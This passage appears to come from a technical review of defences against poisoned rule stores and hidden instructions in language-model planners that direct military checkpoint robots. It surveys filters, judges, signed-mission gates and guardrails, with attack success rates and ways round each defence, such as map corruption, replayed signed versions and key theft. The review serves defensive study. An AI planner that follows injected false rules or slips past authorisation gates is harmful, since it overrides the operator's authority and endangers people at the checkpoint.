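The models are a larger source of doubt. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini are well behind the best models of 2026, and Noor and Jiang's results suggest that some current models resist simple hidden instructions much better. But 0 successes in 16 trials is compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate of up to about 19%, and one success is enough to leave a lasting rule. If a model followed 5% of hidden instructions, 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰).

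Frontier models may also be too large to run on a computer at a checkpoint. Even Nemotron, which followed nearly every hidden instruction, has 30 billion parameters, while the models in the April tests have at most 8 billion.

Resisting hidden instructions is also a different skill from recognising a false rule. A model can learn to ignore commands in a photograph because photographs have no authority over it. But a false rule from the policy store arrives in the part of the prompt reserved for rules the planner is supposed to follow, so a model that follows its rules more faithfully might also be more likely to follow the false one. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) avoids relying on the model's judgement by treating the planner as untrusted and limiting it to a signed mission. No one has publicly tested whether frontier models would detect a false rule of engagement in a policy store.

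## Can false rules be detected before the planner reads them?

A filter between the policy store and the planner can catch some false rules. In July, Solanki and colleagues tested such a filter, and it separated 24 false rules from 60 genuine ones without a mistake. But the filter had learned from those same 60 genuine rules, so the result doesn't show how often it would reject a genuine rule that a commander added later. Comparing rules already in the store with a protected copy would be simpler and would also reveal deletions.

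### How CLD-KB works

Solanki and colleagues named the filter CLD-KB (Cyber-Layered Defense for Knowledge Base). It works entirely on embeddings, so it makes no extra calls to a language model. When the system starts, the filter prepares two tests from the embeddings of all the genuine rules.

The boundary test treats each rule's embedding as a point in 768-dimensional space and uses a one-class support vector machine to learn a boundary around the genuine rules. This method needs no examples of false rules, which a defender rarely has in advance. It scores each rule on how well it fits among the genuine ones, and a rule fails if it scores below the third percentile of the genuine rules' scores.

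The spread test uses the store's three categories: workflow, rules of engagement and capability. A genuine rule should lie close to other rules in its own category and farther from the rest. The false rules in the July attack mixed vocabulary from all three categories to match as many orders as possible, so they lay about equally far from each. A rule fails the test if its distances to the three categories are too similar.

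CLD-KB rejects a rule that fails either test. The retriever supplies ten candidates for each order instead of three, ranked by similarity, so that replacements are available. The filter works down the list until three rules have passed, and only those three reach the planner. In the July example of an order to secure all the gates, the false rule ranked first. Once the filter rejects it, the two genuine rules below it move up, and the rule it had pushed out returns to third place. A filter that made no mistakes would therefore give the planner the same rules it would have received without the attack. CLD-KB also permanently deletes each rejected rule from the store.

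### The spread test in numbers

The cosine distance between two rules is 1 minus their cosine similarity, so identical embeddings are at distance 0. For a rule r and a category c, the filter finds the nearest rule in that category:

d(r, c) = the smallest value of 1 − e_r · e_s among all rules s in category c.

It then subtracts the smallest of the three results from the largest:

spread(r) = max d(r, c) − min d(r, c).

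A rule with a spread below 0.17 fails. The distances in this table are invented:

| Rule | To workflow | To rules of engagement | To capability | Spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine capability rule: drones only observe | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.27 | Pass |
| False rule about where to post the robots | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.08 | Fail |
| New genuine workflow rule: ground vehicles wait for a drone's report | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 | Fail |
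| The same workflow rule, already in the store | 0 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.30 | Pass |

The capability rule's spread is 0.38 − 0.11 = 0.27. The false rule is nearly as close to one category as to another, so its spread is only 0.27 − 0.19 = 0.08.

The last two rows show the same rule with the same wording. Once the rule is in the store, its nearest neighbour in the workflow category is itself, at distance 0, which raises its spread from 0.14 to 0.30. A well-designed program would not compare the rule with itself, but the July paper does not specify whether CLD-KB avoids this. If it doesn't, the genuine rules in the experiment had an advantage that no newly arrived rule would have.

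### Results on 84 rules

Solanki and colleagues compared CLD-KB with five standard methods for finding unusual data:

| Method | False rules found, out of 24 | Genuine rules rejected, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| CLD-KB | 24 | 0 |
| Boundary test alone | 24 | 1 |
| Isolation Forest | 13 | 0 |
| K-Means | 13 | 1 |
| DBSCAN | 0 | Not stated |
| LOF | 0 | Not stated |

(The paper does not list the genuine rules that Isolation Forest and K-Means rejected, but its F1 scores of 0.703 and 0.684 imply these counts.)

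DBSCAN and LOF, which flag points in sparsely populated regions, detected none of the false rules because these resembled typical orders and so lay near the middle of the data. K-Means sorts points into groups, and Isolation Forest flags points that random cuts easily separate from the others. Both missed nearly half the false rules.

With CLD-KB running, no false rule reached the planner's prompt on any of the 20 test orders, even with 20 false rules in the store. The filter added about 7 milliseconds per mission, less than 0.04% of the total time. This short delay is an advantage on a small computer at a checkpoint, where a single call to a language model can take seconds.

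The perfect score on the 20 orders is weaker evidence than it looks. Because CLD-KB deletes the rules it rejects, each order may have left fewer false rules in the store for the next. The paper does not mention restoring them between orders, and if the researchers didn't, the later orders tested very little. The score also counts only false rules in the prompt, so a filter that rejected everything would get 100% too. Since the 20 false rules could fill all ten candidate places, CLD-KB might not have had three genuine rules to choose from on the first few orders. Solanki and colleagues say that ten candidates were enough, but they don't report how many genuine rules each prompt contained.

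### Would it accept a new genuine rule?

CLD-KB's main advantage over the boundary test alone is that it rejected no genuine rules, while the boundary test rejected one. Combining the two tests can't explain this difference. CLD-KB rejects every rule that fails the boundary test, so with the same settings it would reject at least as many genuine rules. The two methods must therefore have used different settings. The boundary test alone also found all 24 false rules, so the spread test, the new part of the design, added no detections in this experiment.

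The spread test's cutoff is also a problem. Every genuine rule had a spread above 0.20 and every false rule had one below 0.15, and Solanki and colleagues set the cutoff between them, at 0.17. Anyone who sees a gap like this and puts the cutoff inside it will get a perfect score on that data. A fair test would fix the cutoff first, then apply it to new genuine rules and to false rules written by people who had no part in designing the filter.

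Even with fresh rules, the samples would be too small to rule out considerable error. Detecting 24 out of 24 false rules is compatible at 95% confidence with a true detection rate as low as 86%, and 0 wrongful rejections out of 60 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 6%. These ranges assume independent examples, but the 24 false rules may not be independent because they all came from one recipe.

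The published settings also suggest that the boundary test may reject almost any new rule. The test measures the resemblance between two rules as exp(−0.1 × D), where D is the squared distance between their embeddings after the software rescales each of the 768 numbers to a variance of 1 across the store. This fixes the average D between two different stored rules at about 1,560 (2 × 768 × 60/59). A pair at that distance has a resemblance of exp(−156), or roughly 10⁻⁶⁸. Even at a tenth of that distance, the resemblance is only about 0.0000002.

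With these settings, each stored rule effectively resembles only itself, so the boundary amounts to a list of the 60 original rules. Such a filter would find all 24 false rules, as the boundary test did, but it would also reject the next genuine rule from headquarters. This would also explain why CLD-KB rejected none of the genuine rules. A cutoff at the third percentile of 60 different scores should reject one or two of them, but it could reject none if the scores were practically tied. However, the researchers' code may not match the settings in the paper. Running the filter on a few dozen new genuine rules would show whether it wrongly rejects them.

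### False rules of a different kind

The spread test relies on false rules mixing categories, but an attacker could write one in the style of a single category. Solanki and colleagues accept that such a rule could pass the test. They expect the boundary test to catch it, but leave single-category rules, paraphrases and attackers who adapt to the filter for future work.

This is the most important gap for rules of engagement. A false rule that loosens the conditions for using force would read like a rule of engagement because it covers the same subject. Solanki and colleagues describe CLD-KB blocking their false lost-communications rule but give no score for it. All the false rules they tested were about gathering the robots at one gate.

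An embedding captures what a rule is about better than what it permits. If someone removes the condition that sensors must confirm hostile intent, the altered rule still concerns vehicles, intent and force, so its embedding may barely change. A detection boundary loose enough to accept a genuine rule that an officer has reworded could easily accept the altered rule too.

The test rules fall into three distinct categories, but a real military's rules may not, because many would combine a task with a restriction on the use of force. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that a store without clear categories might need different thresholds, and that the boundary might behave differently with more rules.

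### Deletion after one flag

Suppose the restriction from the earlier example, which bars drones from crossing the river into a neutral country, arrives a week after the system started. None of the original rules mentions rivers or borders, so the boundary test may well reject it. If it does, CLD-KB deletes the rule when it first checks it, and the planner can send a drone across the river on the next order. Solanki and colleagues consider it a benefit that the store cleans itself without an operator, but here that means nobody learns the restriction is gone.

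A safer design would set the suspect rule aside, alert an officer and record the decision. While the officer decides, leaving out a suspect permission makes the robots more cautious, but leaving out a suspect restriction makes them less cautious, so it is usually safer to obey a restriction until somebody has checked it. An enemy could exploit this by inserting false restrictions to delay the robots, but a short delay that the operator knows about does less harm than an unexplained flight over a neutral country.

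Retraining the filter whenever the rules change would stop it from rejecting the river rule, but someone would first have to confirm that the new rule was genuine. If the filter retrained automatically on the store's contents, it would learn to treat any undetected false rule as normal.

### Comparing the store with a clean copy

CLD-KB must start with a store that contains only genuine rules. A force that has such a store can make a copy, keep it where an attacker with access to the store can't alter it, and compare the two before each mission. An exact comparison would find all 24 false rules and reject none of the 60 genuine ones. It needs no training or cutoff, and comparing 60 short texts should take well under 7 milliseconds. It would also reveal a deleted rule, which CLD-KB cannot detect because a missing rule has no embedding to test.

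Anomaly detection is therefore useful mainly for rules that arrive after someone has made the copy. A digital signature can establish who sent a new rule, but an insider may have the authority to sign a harmful one, and an intruder may have taken over the account of someone with that authority. An unusual embedding could at least prompt another officer to read the rule before it takes effect.

The harm from false alarms depends on whether flagged rules are reviewed or deleted. If a force adds 200 rules in a year and one is false, a filter that flags the false rule and 6% of the genuine ones produces about 13 alerts, 12 of them mistaken. An officer could easily review these, at about one a month. If the filter deleted the flagged rules instead, the force would lose about 12 genuine rules a year.

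### When the judge reads the same false rule

The checkpoint planner's other safeguard is the judge model. In the April design by Solanki and colleagues, the judge receives the plan and its context. If that context includes a false rule sending every robot to the north gate, a plan that sends them there complies with the rules the judge was given. The judge might even fail a sensible plan for disobeying the false rule.

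The April judge also checks gate coverage, so it might catch this plan. A false rule of engagement would be harder to catch, because the rest of the judge's prompt might not contradict it. Using the same model as planner and judge adds to the risk, since wording that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. Using a different model as the judge would reduce that risk, but it would still read the same false rule.

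The July judge checks the prompt's rules against a copy of the store that the attacker hasn't altered. A language model is an odd choice for this, because ordinary software can check without error whether a text is on a list. The paper also describes the judge recognising that a retrieved rule contradicts the meaning of a genuine one. That does call for a language model, but Solanki and colleagues don't report how often the judge got such comparisons right.

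It is also unclear whether this judge is part of the defence or only part of the experiment. If a command post had the clean copy during missions, the judge could stop every plan based on a false rule, and CLD-KB would add little. But the researchers may have used the copy only to score their tests, in which case a planner in the field would have no such judge.

A judge is most useful when it checks the plan against something the attacker couldn't change. The second model in Xie and Wei-Kocsis's robot-car tests checked the plan against the user's instruction, which the backdoor had left intact.

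### Defences from question answering

Most defences against retrieval poisoning protect systems that answer factual questions. RobustRAG has the model answer from separate groups of documents and then combines the answers (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*). TrustRAG removes documents that are suspiciously alike, then has the model compare the rest with what it learned in training (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *TrustRAG*). RAGForensics looks for the false documents after a user has reported a wrong answer (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter and also retests RobustRAG.

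| Defence | What it assumes | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| CLD-KB | False rules mix categories or lie outside the learned boundary | 7 milliseconds, no model calls |
| RobustRAG | Useful genuine documents outnumber false ones | 1.2 to 3.7 times the normal run time according to Xiang and colleagues, 11 to 12 times according to Zhou and colleagues |
| TrustRAG | False documents resemble each other, or the model already knows the subject | About twice the normal run time |
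| RAGForensics | Someone has noticed a wrong answer, and the attacker intended that answer | One model call for each document examined |
| GuardRAG | At least three similar false documents are among those retrieved | Clustering of about ten documents, no model calls |

Solanki and colleagues discuss RobustRAG, TrustRAG and RAGForensics but did not test them on the checkpoint rules. They considered a direct comparison infeasible because these defences are designed for large open collections. TrustRAG's code is public, though, so adapting it to 60 rules looks possible, and the results would show whether a specialised filter was necessary.

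In RobustRAG's simplest version, the model answers the question once from each document, and the software counts how many answers contain each keyword. With ten documents, it keeps only keywords that appear in at least two of the ten answers. One false document can affect only one answer, so the software drops a name that appears only there. The model then writes its final answer from the remaining keywords.

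Because one document's influence has a fixed limit, Xiang and colleagues could prove that some answers would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one of the ten documents. The proof covered 26% to 38% of short-answer questions, depending on the model, the questions and how the answers were combined. Actual attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time. The guarantee disappears when five of the ten documents are false.

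Later tests were less favourable, partly because they used more false documents. Jiao and colleagues found that with Llama-2-13B and three false documents, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rate from around 70% to between 20% and 33%. With five false documents, attacks still succeeded 62% to 76% of the time. With GPT-4o, RobustRAG made little consistent difference and sometimes did worse than no defence.

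Counting how many answers contain a word is badly suited to rules of engagement. Web pages on the same subject repeat one another, so a fact that appears on only one page is suspect, but a restriction may appear in only one rule and still be binding. With three rules in the prompt, RobustRAG's default threshold would keep a word that appeared in only one answer, so a false rule would survive. Raising the threshold to two would remove the false rule, but also any genuine restriction that the other rules didn't repeat.

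TrustRAG's defence against a single false document depends largely on what the model already knows. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B and one false document per question, PoisonedRAG attacks succeeded 70% to 81% of the time without a defence. Removing similar documents lowered the rate only to between 47% and 50%, because a single false document has no near-copies to match it with. Adding the comparison with the model's own knowledge lowered it to between 9% and 18%. But Llama could already answer 38% to 75% of these questions without any documents. It has no comparable knowledge of where a particular checkpoint's drones may fly, and it might discard a genuine but unusual rule, such as the river restriction, because the rule looked wrong.

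GuardRAG would not remove the single false rule in the July experiment, because it never removes a group of fewer than three. It performed well against the attack it was designed for. With five false documents per question from PoisonedRAG, the attack's average success rate across six models was between 1% and 8%, depending on the collection. An attacker who knew how the filter worked succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the filter.

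GuardRAG's mistakes would be more serious at a checkpoint. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct documents, GuardRAG removed over a third of the genuine documents, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. It could likewise flag several genuine rules about gate coverage as a coordinated attack.

RAGForensics may be the easiest of the four to adapt, because it doesn't depend on a majority of documents or on the model's general knowledge. Suppose all the robots have gone to the north gate, and the operator reports it. The software retrieves the rules for that order again and asks a model to check, one rule at a time, whether the rule encourages the reported plan. It removes those that do, retrieves replacements and repeats the check until a full set of rules has passed.

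On factual questions, Zhang and colleagues found that this tracing method missed at most 3.2% of false texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of genuine ones. When they added wording intended to mislead the tracing model, neither error rate rose above 5%. The method can't trace attacks that aim only to cause random errors, because the reported answer then gives little evidence of which text was responsible.

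RAGForensics also identifies texts that encouraged a bad result, whether or not they are false. It might therefore remove a genuine rule, such as the one on low batteries, because it led to a bad plan. An officer should read the suspect rule before anyone deletes it, but by then the robots have already acted on it.

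## Can signed orders keep a misled planner within its authority?

Signed orders can keep a planner within limits that software can check, such as which robot may go where and until when. The operator signs these limits before the mission, and an authorisation gate checks each proposed action against them. A false rule in the planner's prompt can change what the planner proposes, but not what the robots have permission to do. The gate enforces whatever the operator signed, including any mistakes, and it can't determine whether an approaching driver is hostile.

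### Safe actions and authorised actions

A drone that flies to the wrong gate at a sensible height and hits nothing has acted safely but without authorisation. A patrol the operator ordered can also become unsafe, for example when a helicopter crosses its route.

Most defences for robots controlled by language models check for physical danger. *AuthGuard-R*, a September 2026 preprint by Saidattu Chepuri and Vikas Srivastava, addresses harmless-looking actions that nobody authorised. In their example, a hospital robot is carrying medicine to one nurse station when its camera picks up a notice redirecting all deliveries to another. The new route is safe and the notice may be true, but whoever put it up has no authority over the delivery.

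Chepuri and Srivastava assume that an attacker fully controls what the planner proposes. Before the mission, a program turns the operator's order into a structured list: the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, numerical limits, conditions that must hold, an expiry time and a single-use number. The operator reviews the list and signs it digitally. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If even one character of the signed list changes, the check fails.

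Each part of a proposed action also carries a provenance label, which records where it entered the system. The sources are an operator, a supervisor, a trusted sensor, a camera, audio, retrieval, memory and the model itself. Only an operator or supervisor may set a destination, while a trusted sensor may update the robot's position. Retrieved text may inform the plan but can't change the mission. Software outside the model has to assign the labels, because a misled model could label its own destination as the operator's.

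The checkpoint planner's genuine rules also arrive by retrieval, so the gate would give them no more authority than a false one. Any rule that has to bind the robots must therefore be written into the signed mission. Chepuri and Srivastava allow a language model to draft the mission from the operator's order. If that model drew on a poisoned policy store, the false rule could enter the draft, and the operator's review might be the last chance to catch it.

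### One patrol order through both gates

Suppose an operator orders Drone 2 to patrol the road between the north and east gates until 18:00. The signed mission lets it fly and use its camera along that road, at heights of 40 to 80 metres. It may return to base only if its battery falls below 20%. Someone has added a false rule to the policy store that sends every drone to the west gate.

The authorisation gate checks the signature, the expiry time, whether the mission is still active, the robot's identity and then each field of the proposed action. One failed check is enough for a rejection. A separate safety gate checks the action against physical conditions, and the drone's controller receives only actions that both gates accept. Here is what each gate would decide on its own:

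| Proposed action | Authorisation gate | Safety gate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to the east gate at 50 metres | Accept | Accept | The drone flies |
| Fly to the west gate at 50 metres | Reject: outside the signed region | Accept | Blocked |
| Fly to the east gate with a helicopter in the way | Accept | Reject | Blocked |
| Fly to the east gate at 18:05 | Reject: expired | Accept | Blocked |
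| Return to base with the battery at 80% | Reject: condition not met | Accept | Blocked |
| Hover at the north gate until 18:00 | Accept | Accept | The drone hovers |

In the last row, the drone hovers at the north gate, which the mission allows, but this leaves the east gate unwatched. The authorization gate limits what the drone may do but doesn't make it complete the mission.

In the July experiment by Solanki and colleagues, false rules gathered the whole team at one gate. Signed orders might not prevent this. If each robot's mission lets it visit every gate, all of them can go to the north gate without any robot exceeding its authority. To prevent that, the missions would need a condition such as "leave a gate only if another robot is there", along with a trusted report of where every robot is.

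The gate handles reused orders better. When the patrol ends, the gate marks the mission's number as used, so an enemy who recorded the order can't restart the patrol by sending it again. But if someone restores the gate's computer from a backup made during the patrol, that record is lost and the old mission becomes active again until it expires. The signed mission also names Drone 2, so a copy gives no authority to a ground robot.

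If the gate crashes or can't verify something, it blocks ordinary actions. Chepuri and Srivastava allow a few emergency actions approved in advance, such as stopping or returning to a marked safe position. At a checkpoint, blocking everything could let a hostile truck through, so a force would have to decide beforehand whether closing the road is one of the emergency actions.

The gate also logs every decision. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, which is a short fingerprint computed from its text, so changing an old entry alters every later fingerprint. An intruder could still replace the entire log unless the system regularly stores the latest fingerprint somewhere else. This log would provide the tamper-evident record that Nagaraja and colleagues found missing from the robot they modelled.

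### How the gate performed

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 unauthorised actions and 7 legitimate ones by hand. A safety gate alone accepted all 18, while the two gates together blocked the 11 and accepted the 7. Because every unauthorised action was designed to pass the safety rules, the test illustrates the difference between safety and authority but doesn't show how often a good safety gate would miss an attack. Seven legitimate actions are also too few to establish that wrongful rejections are rare. Even with none observed, the 95% confidence interval for their rate extends to 41%.

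They then gave two language models a genuine mission and false information from an untrusted source, such as a printed note. Each run had ten trials in each of six categories, which included changing the destination, swapping an object and exceeding a numerical limit. In the fixed attacks, the false instruction followed a template and became more forceful over up to three rounds. In the adaptive attacks, a second copy of the model rewrote the instruction in response to the planner's reply.

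| Planner | Attack | Planner followed the change | Gate blocked the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

The models responded very differently to the fixed attacks. Claude almost always resisted, except when the attack swapped one object for another, which worked all ten times. Qwen followed every instruction in five of the six categories. Qwen is also one of the four models from the April checkpoint tests, so it is a realistic choice for a small computer in the field.

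A correctly written gate should get the perfect score this one did, because the researchers counted an attack as successful only when the planner's action changed a protected part of the signed mission, and the gate is designed to reject exactly those actions. The 109 rejections are decent evidence that the software handles five of the six kinds of change without obvious bugs, but they can't establish how often a gate would fail in the field. The trials didn't test the gate on the sixth kind, using a capability that the mission hadn't granted, because neither model ever followed an instruction to do so.

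Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary. The tests used no physical robot or robot simulator, and the missions weren't military. They also don't report how many legitimate actions the gate accepted from the live planners.

One failure in the trials came from an omission in the signed policy. In an early Claude run, the gate accepted a return to base that the researchers had meant to allow only when a trusted sensor reported a low battery. They had left out that condition, so the gate applied the policy correctly. When they added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it. The paper doesn't make clear whether this corrected case is among the 109.

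If the operator of the checkpoint patrol made the same omission, an enemy could use a false message to send Drone 2 home whenever it wanted the road unwatched. The signature would be valid and the log would record an authorised action, so someone would have to compare the signed policy with what the commander had wanted to find the error.

### Correctly signed but wrong

A valid signature shows who approved a rule and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the rule is lawful, is complete or matches what the commander meant. If a signed restriction named the wrong river, the gate would enforce it as strictly as a correct one.

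Requiring more signatures partly protects against one careless or malicious person. In Chepuri and Srivastava's design, a routine action needs one approval, a riskier one needs two, and the riskiest need a set number of approvals from a larger group. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a stricter option, in which every designated officer must approve before the system may use force.

The number of officers who must approve affects availability as well as security. If any three of five can approve, an enemy has to steal three keys to forge permission, and the unit can still act when two officers are out of contact. If all five must approve, an enemy needs all five keys but can prevent the use of force by jamming one officer's radio. Neither option helps much if all the officers read the same badly worded rule and miss the same mistake.

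### Signing rules that change

A patrol order lasts a few hours. Rules of engagement stay in force longer and change during an operation, so old versions with valid signatures accumulate. If version 1 of a rule lets drones cross the river and version 2 forbids it, an enemy who can't forge a signature could still send the robots version 1 again.

Software suppliers have the same difficulty with updates. The Update Framework, a design for distributing updates securely, requires a device to reject any version older than the latest one it knows to be available. Robots don't always have this protection. On the issue tracker for ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, the user victomteng1997 reported from some basic experiments that old permission files still worked after an administrator had replaced them, because their signatures were still valid. This is one user's account, but *Cybersecurity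 of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, describes a similar weakness, in which compromised components keep their access after their certificates are revoked.

Refusing old versions creates another weakness. ITEA's *Secure Firmware Updates*, a report from a European research programme, warns that an attacker can raise a version number so that devices refuse later genuine updates. If a false rule list numbered 9,999 got through, the robots would reject version 13 from headquarters. The signature should therefore cover the version number, and headquarters needs a way to reset that number if someone steals a key.

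Signing every rule separately also leaves deletions undetected. If an intruder removes the river restriction from a store of 60 rules, the other 59 signatures are still valid. The intruder could also combine genuine rules from different dates into a set that no commander approved, which The Update Framework calls a mix-and-match attack. Headquarters can prevent both by signing the complete list as well, similar to how each message in the Sanremo procedure repeats every rule in force. The gate would then have to enforce the complete list instead of the three rules that the retriever picks.

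### Who holds the keys?

If the command post's computer holds the signing key, an intruder who takes over that computer can sign false rules that pass every check. It is safer for the headquarters that issues the rules to keep the signing key and give the post only the public key, which can verify signatures but not create them.

Local commanders still need a way to tighten the rules. A force could give them a second key and program the gate to permit an action only if both the headquarters' list and the local list permit it. A local officer could then remove permissions but not add them, which is the principle Cole and colleagues state for human commanders. A thief with the local key could stop the robots from working but couldn't authorise force.

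Attackers can also steal keys while an administrator is generating them. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* describes researchers who showed that a tampered copy of the ROS 2 security tools could do this. Whoever held the keys could then impersonate a genuine component. Protecting the rules therefore means protecting the computer that generates the keys, as well as the places that store them.

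### When the link fails

An enemy can keep a robot on old rules by jamming its radio or by using what The Update Framework calls a "freeze" attack, in which the attacker keeps offering files the device already has so that it never learns about new ones. The usual defense is an expiry date, but choosing one is difficult. If permissions last 24 hours, a drone out of contact could act on a withdrawn permission for most of a day, but if they last one hour, an enemy can remove all of them by jamming the link for just over an hour.

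Permissions and restrictions don't need to expire at the same time. Permission to use force could lapse after an hour, while the river restriction stayed in force until headquarters replaced it. However, a robot that hasn't received the update could still be held back by a restriction that headquarters has lifted. Each signed mission in *AuthGuard-R* has only one expiry time, so a force would have to sign the permissions and restrictions separately.

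*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders settle more of this in advance, in an "advance control directive" that would set out the types of mission an autonomous weapon may carry out, the terrain and weather it may operate in, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. Conventional software can check a mission type or a wind speed, but it can't apply a commander's attitude to risk when a drone out of contact meets something the directive didn't anticipate.

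### Who decides what is hostile?

Some of the checkpoint's rules of engagement would fit in a signed mission easily, and others depend on what somebody sees and concludes. The table takes five rules from the list that Solanki and colleagues published:

| Rule of engagement | What software can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Do not pursue people outside the perimeter without authorisation | Whether the destination is inside the perimeter, and whether a signed extension exists | The robot's reported position |
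| Keep a standoff distance until identity and intent are verified | The distance, and whether someone has recorded a verification | The distance sensor and the verification |
| Attempt de-escalation before containment or force | Whether the robot issued a warning first | Whether anyone heard and understood it |
| Only observe and report if non-combatants may be present | Whether the action is observation or reporting | Whoever or whatever reports the non-combatants |
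| Use no force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent | Whether an authorised source has recorded hostile intent | The judgement that the intent is hostile |

In the last row, the gate can only check that a database value is true and came from an approved source. It can't judge whether something is hostile. If an image-recognition program may set that value, an enemy can obtain a valid permission by fooling the program, and the program can also produce one by mistaking a harmless driver for a hostile one. Provenance labels don't prevent this because they record where information came from, not whether it is correct.

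An officer could make the decision instead. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for machine-readable rules, includes an example for a planner that coordinates drones from several countries. The example forbids autonomous use of force and sends every target designation to a human. With a similar rule at the checkpoint, the gate would check for an officer's signed finding about one vehicle, valid for a few minutes. This keeps the judgement with someone who has the authority to make it. But the officer may be looking at the same misleading video as the software, and a vehicle can reach the barrier in seconds.

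Position is easier to measure, but the gate depends on that measurement being correct too. Chepuri and Srivastava note that if the location system reports the wrong room, the gate may approve an action in the wrong place. An enemy who interferes with satellite navigation could likewise make a drone appear to be west of the river when it has already crossed.

### Where RoboGuard gets its rules

The safety gate needs its own rules. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents a gate called RoboGuard, which starts from a few broad rules that a designer writes before the robot is switched on. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.

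A second language model, which is never given the operator's orders, applies these rules to the robot's current map. If the map shows a person in a corridor, for example, the model may write a condition that forbids driving into that part of the corridor. Broad rules can therefore cover places the designer has never seen, unlike a fixed list of regions. Conventional software then compares the planner's proposal with all the conditions and replaces any plan that breaks one.

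The researchers used the RoboPAIR jailbreak on 70 harmful requests in three simulated settings. The robot's planner complied with 92.3% of them without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The latter rate rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and none with it. RoboGuard allowed all ten kinds of safe task.

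The software that checks plans against conditions has a mathematical guarantee that covers only the conditions the second model wrote. Most failures occurred because that model left out a condition, for instance when it had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon.

If someone corrupts the designer's rules, RoboGuard will turn a false rule into strict conditions and enforce them. An attacker who can only add entries to the planner's policy store couldn't change those rules unless the designer had loaded them from the same store. An attacker could also corrupt the map. In one demonstration, RoboGuard imposed no conditions until the robot discovered a person and added that person to the map. Keeping people off the map would therefore remove their protection without changing any rules, and Ravichandran and colleagues accept that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures.

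### PROTEA has no written rules

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of corrupted rules by using a language model, instead of rules, to judge whether each step of a plan is harmful. The system also tracks how earlier steps have changed the surroundings. This should help it notice harm that builds up gradually, such as a plan to pour detergent into a glass and, much later, empty the glass into a coffee maker.

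Altaweel and colleagues tested the idea on household plans into which they had inserted harmful steps. Six models found between 51% and 96% of the malicious plans when they judged each plan as a whole. Judging step by step helped the weaker models but made some of the stronger ones flag too many harmless plans. The share of Grok-3-mini's flagged plans that were malicious fell from 93% with whole-plan judging to 69% with step-by-step judging.

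Rules in the policy store, whether false or genuine, can't reach this judge, which assesses harm by standards learned in training. It might allow a peaceful flight into neutral airspace and block a use of force that the commander had lawfully approved. An attacker would have to tamper with the model to corrupt those standards, for example through a supplier, and a buyer would have trouble finding the change because there is no list of rules to inspect. Altaweel and colleagues assume that the judge is trustworthy.

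### FORGE and rules in formal logic

FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, designed for software agents and not for robots, is closer to the authorisation gate. Its rules are in Datalog, a language of if-then statements that always gives a definite answer from a finite set of facts. A rule for the checkpoint might be:

`Deny(a) :- UsesForce(a), not OfficerConfirmed(a).`

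This means "deny action a if it uses force and no officer has confirmed it". FORGE also records which earlier messages and results could have influenced each action, so it could check that a warning came before force, or that a clearance for a truck came from the duty officer and not from a sign.

When no rule allows or denies an action, FORGE applies a default that the user has chosen. Countries' rules of engagement also differ on this default. "Deny" matches the convention that Cole and colleagues use, while "allow" is closer to US practice. The signed mission in *AuthGuard-R* permits only what the operator has listed, so users can't choose a different default.

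FORGE gave good results on office and customer-service tasks, though it can reduce the number of ordinary tasks agents complete. In one set of tests, hidden instructions succeeded 14.1% of the time against an agent with a simple defence. Adding FORGE reduced this to 0.9%, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%, and to 33.2% under a stricter policy. In simulated airline customer service, the task success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, partly because FORGE returned its reason for blocking an action and agents could try again. The check usually took less than a millisecond.

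Palumbo and colleagues guarantee only that FORGE enforces its policy, if every relevant action passes through it and the recorded facts are accurate. The guarantee does not cover attacks that change the policy. They let a language model translate written rules into Datalog, but warn that it may omit or invent conditions. They recommend checking that every written requirement has a formal rule and every formal rule has a written source. This check could have caught the missing battery condition in the return-to-base case, if the written instructions included it.

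| Defence | Where its rules come from | If someone corrupts that source | What else it has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation gate | A mission that the operator signs | It enforces the false mission | Keys, clock, robot's position, record of used missions |
| RoboGuard | Broad rules that a designer writes in advance | It turns false rules into strict conditions | The map and the model that interprets the rules |
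| PROTEA | The judge model's training | It may approve harmful plans, with no written rule to inspect | The description of the surroundings |
| FORGE | Datalog rules fixed before the agent starts | It enforces the false rules | The record of events and the translation into Datalog |

No published test appears to have put any of the four between a planner with a poisoned policy store and a team of military robots. They would resist such an attack mainly because their rules come from outside that store. A force could easily lose this protection by filling the gate's signed missions automatically from the policy store, since a false rule would then reach both the planner and the gate.

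## Can a violation spread across several robots be detected?

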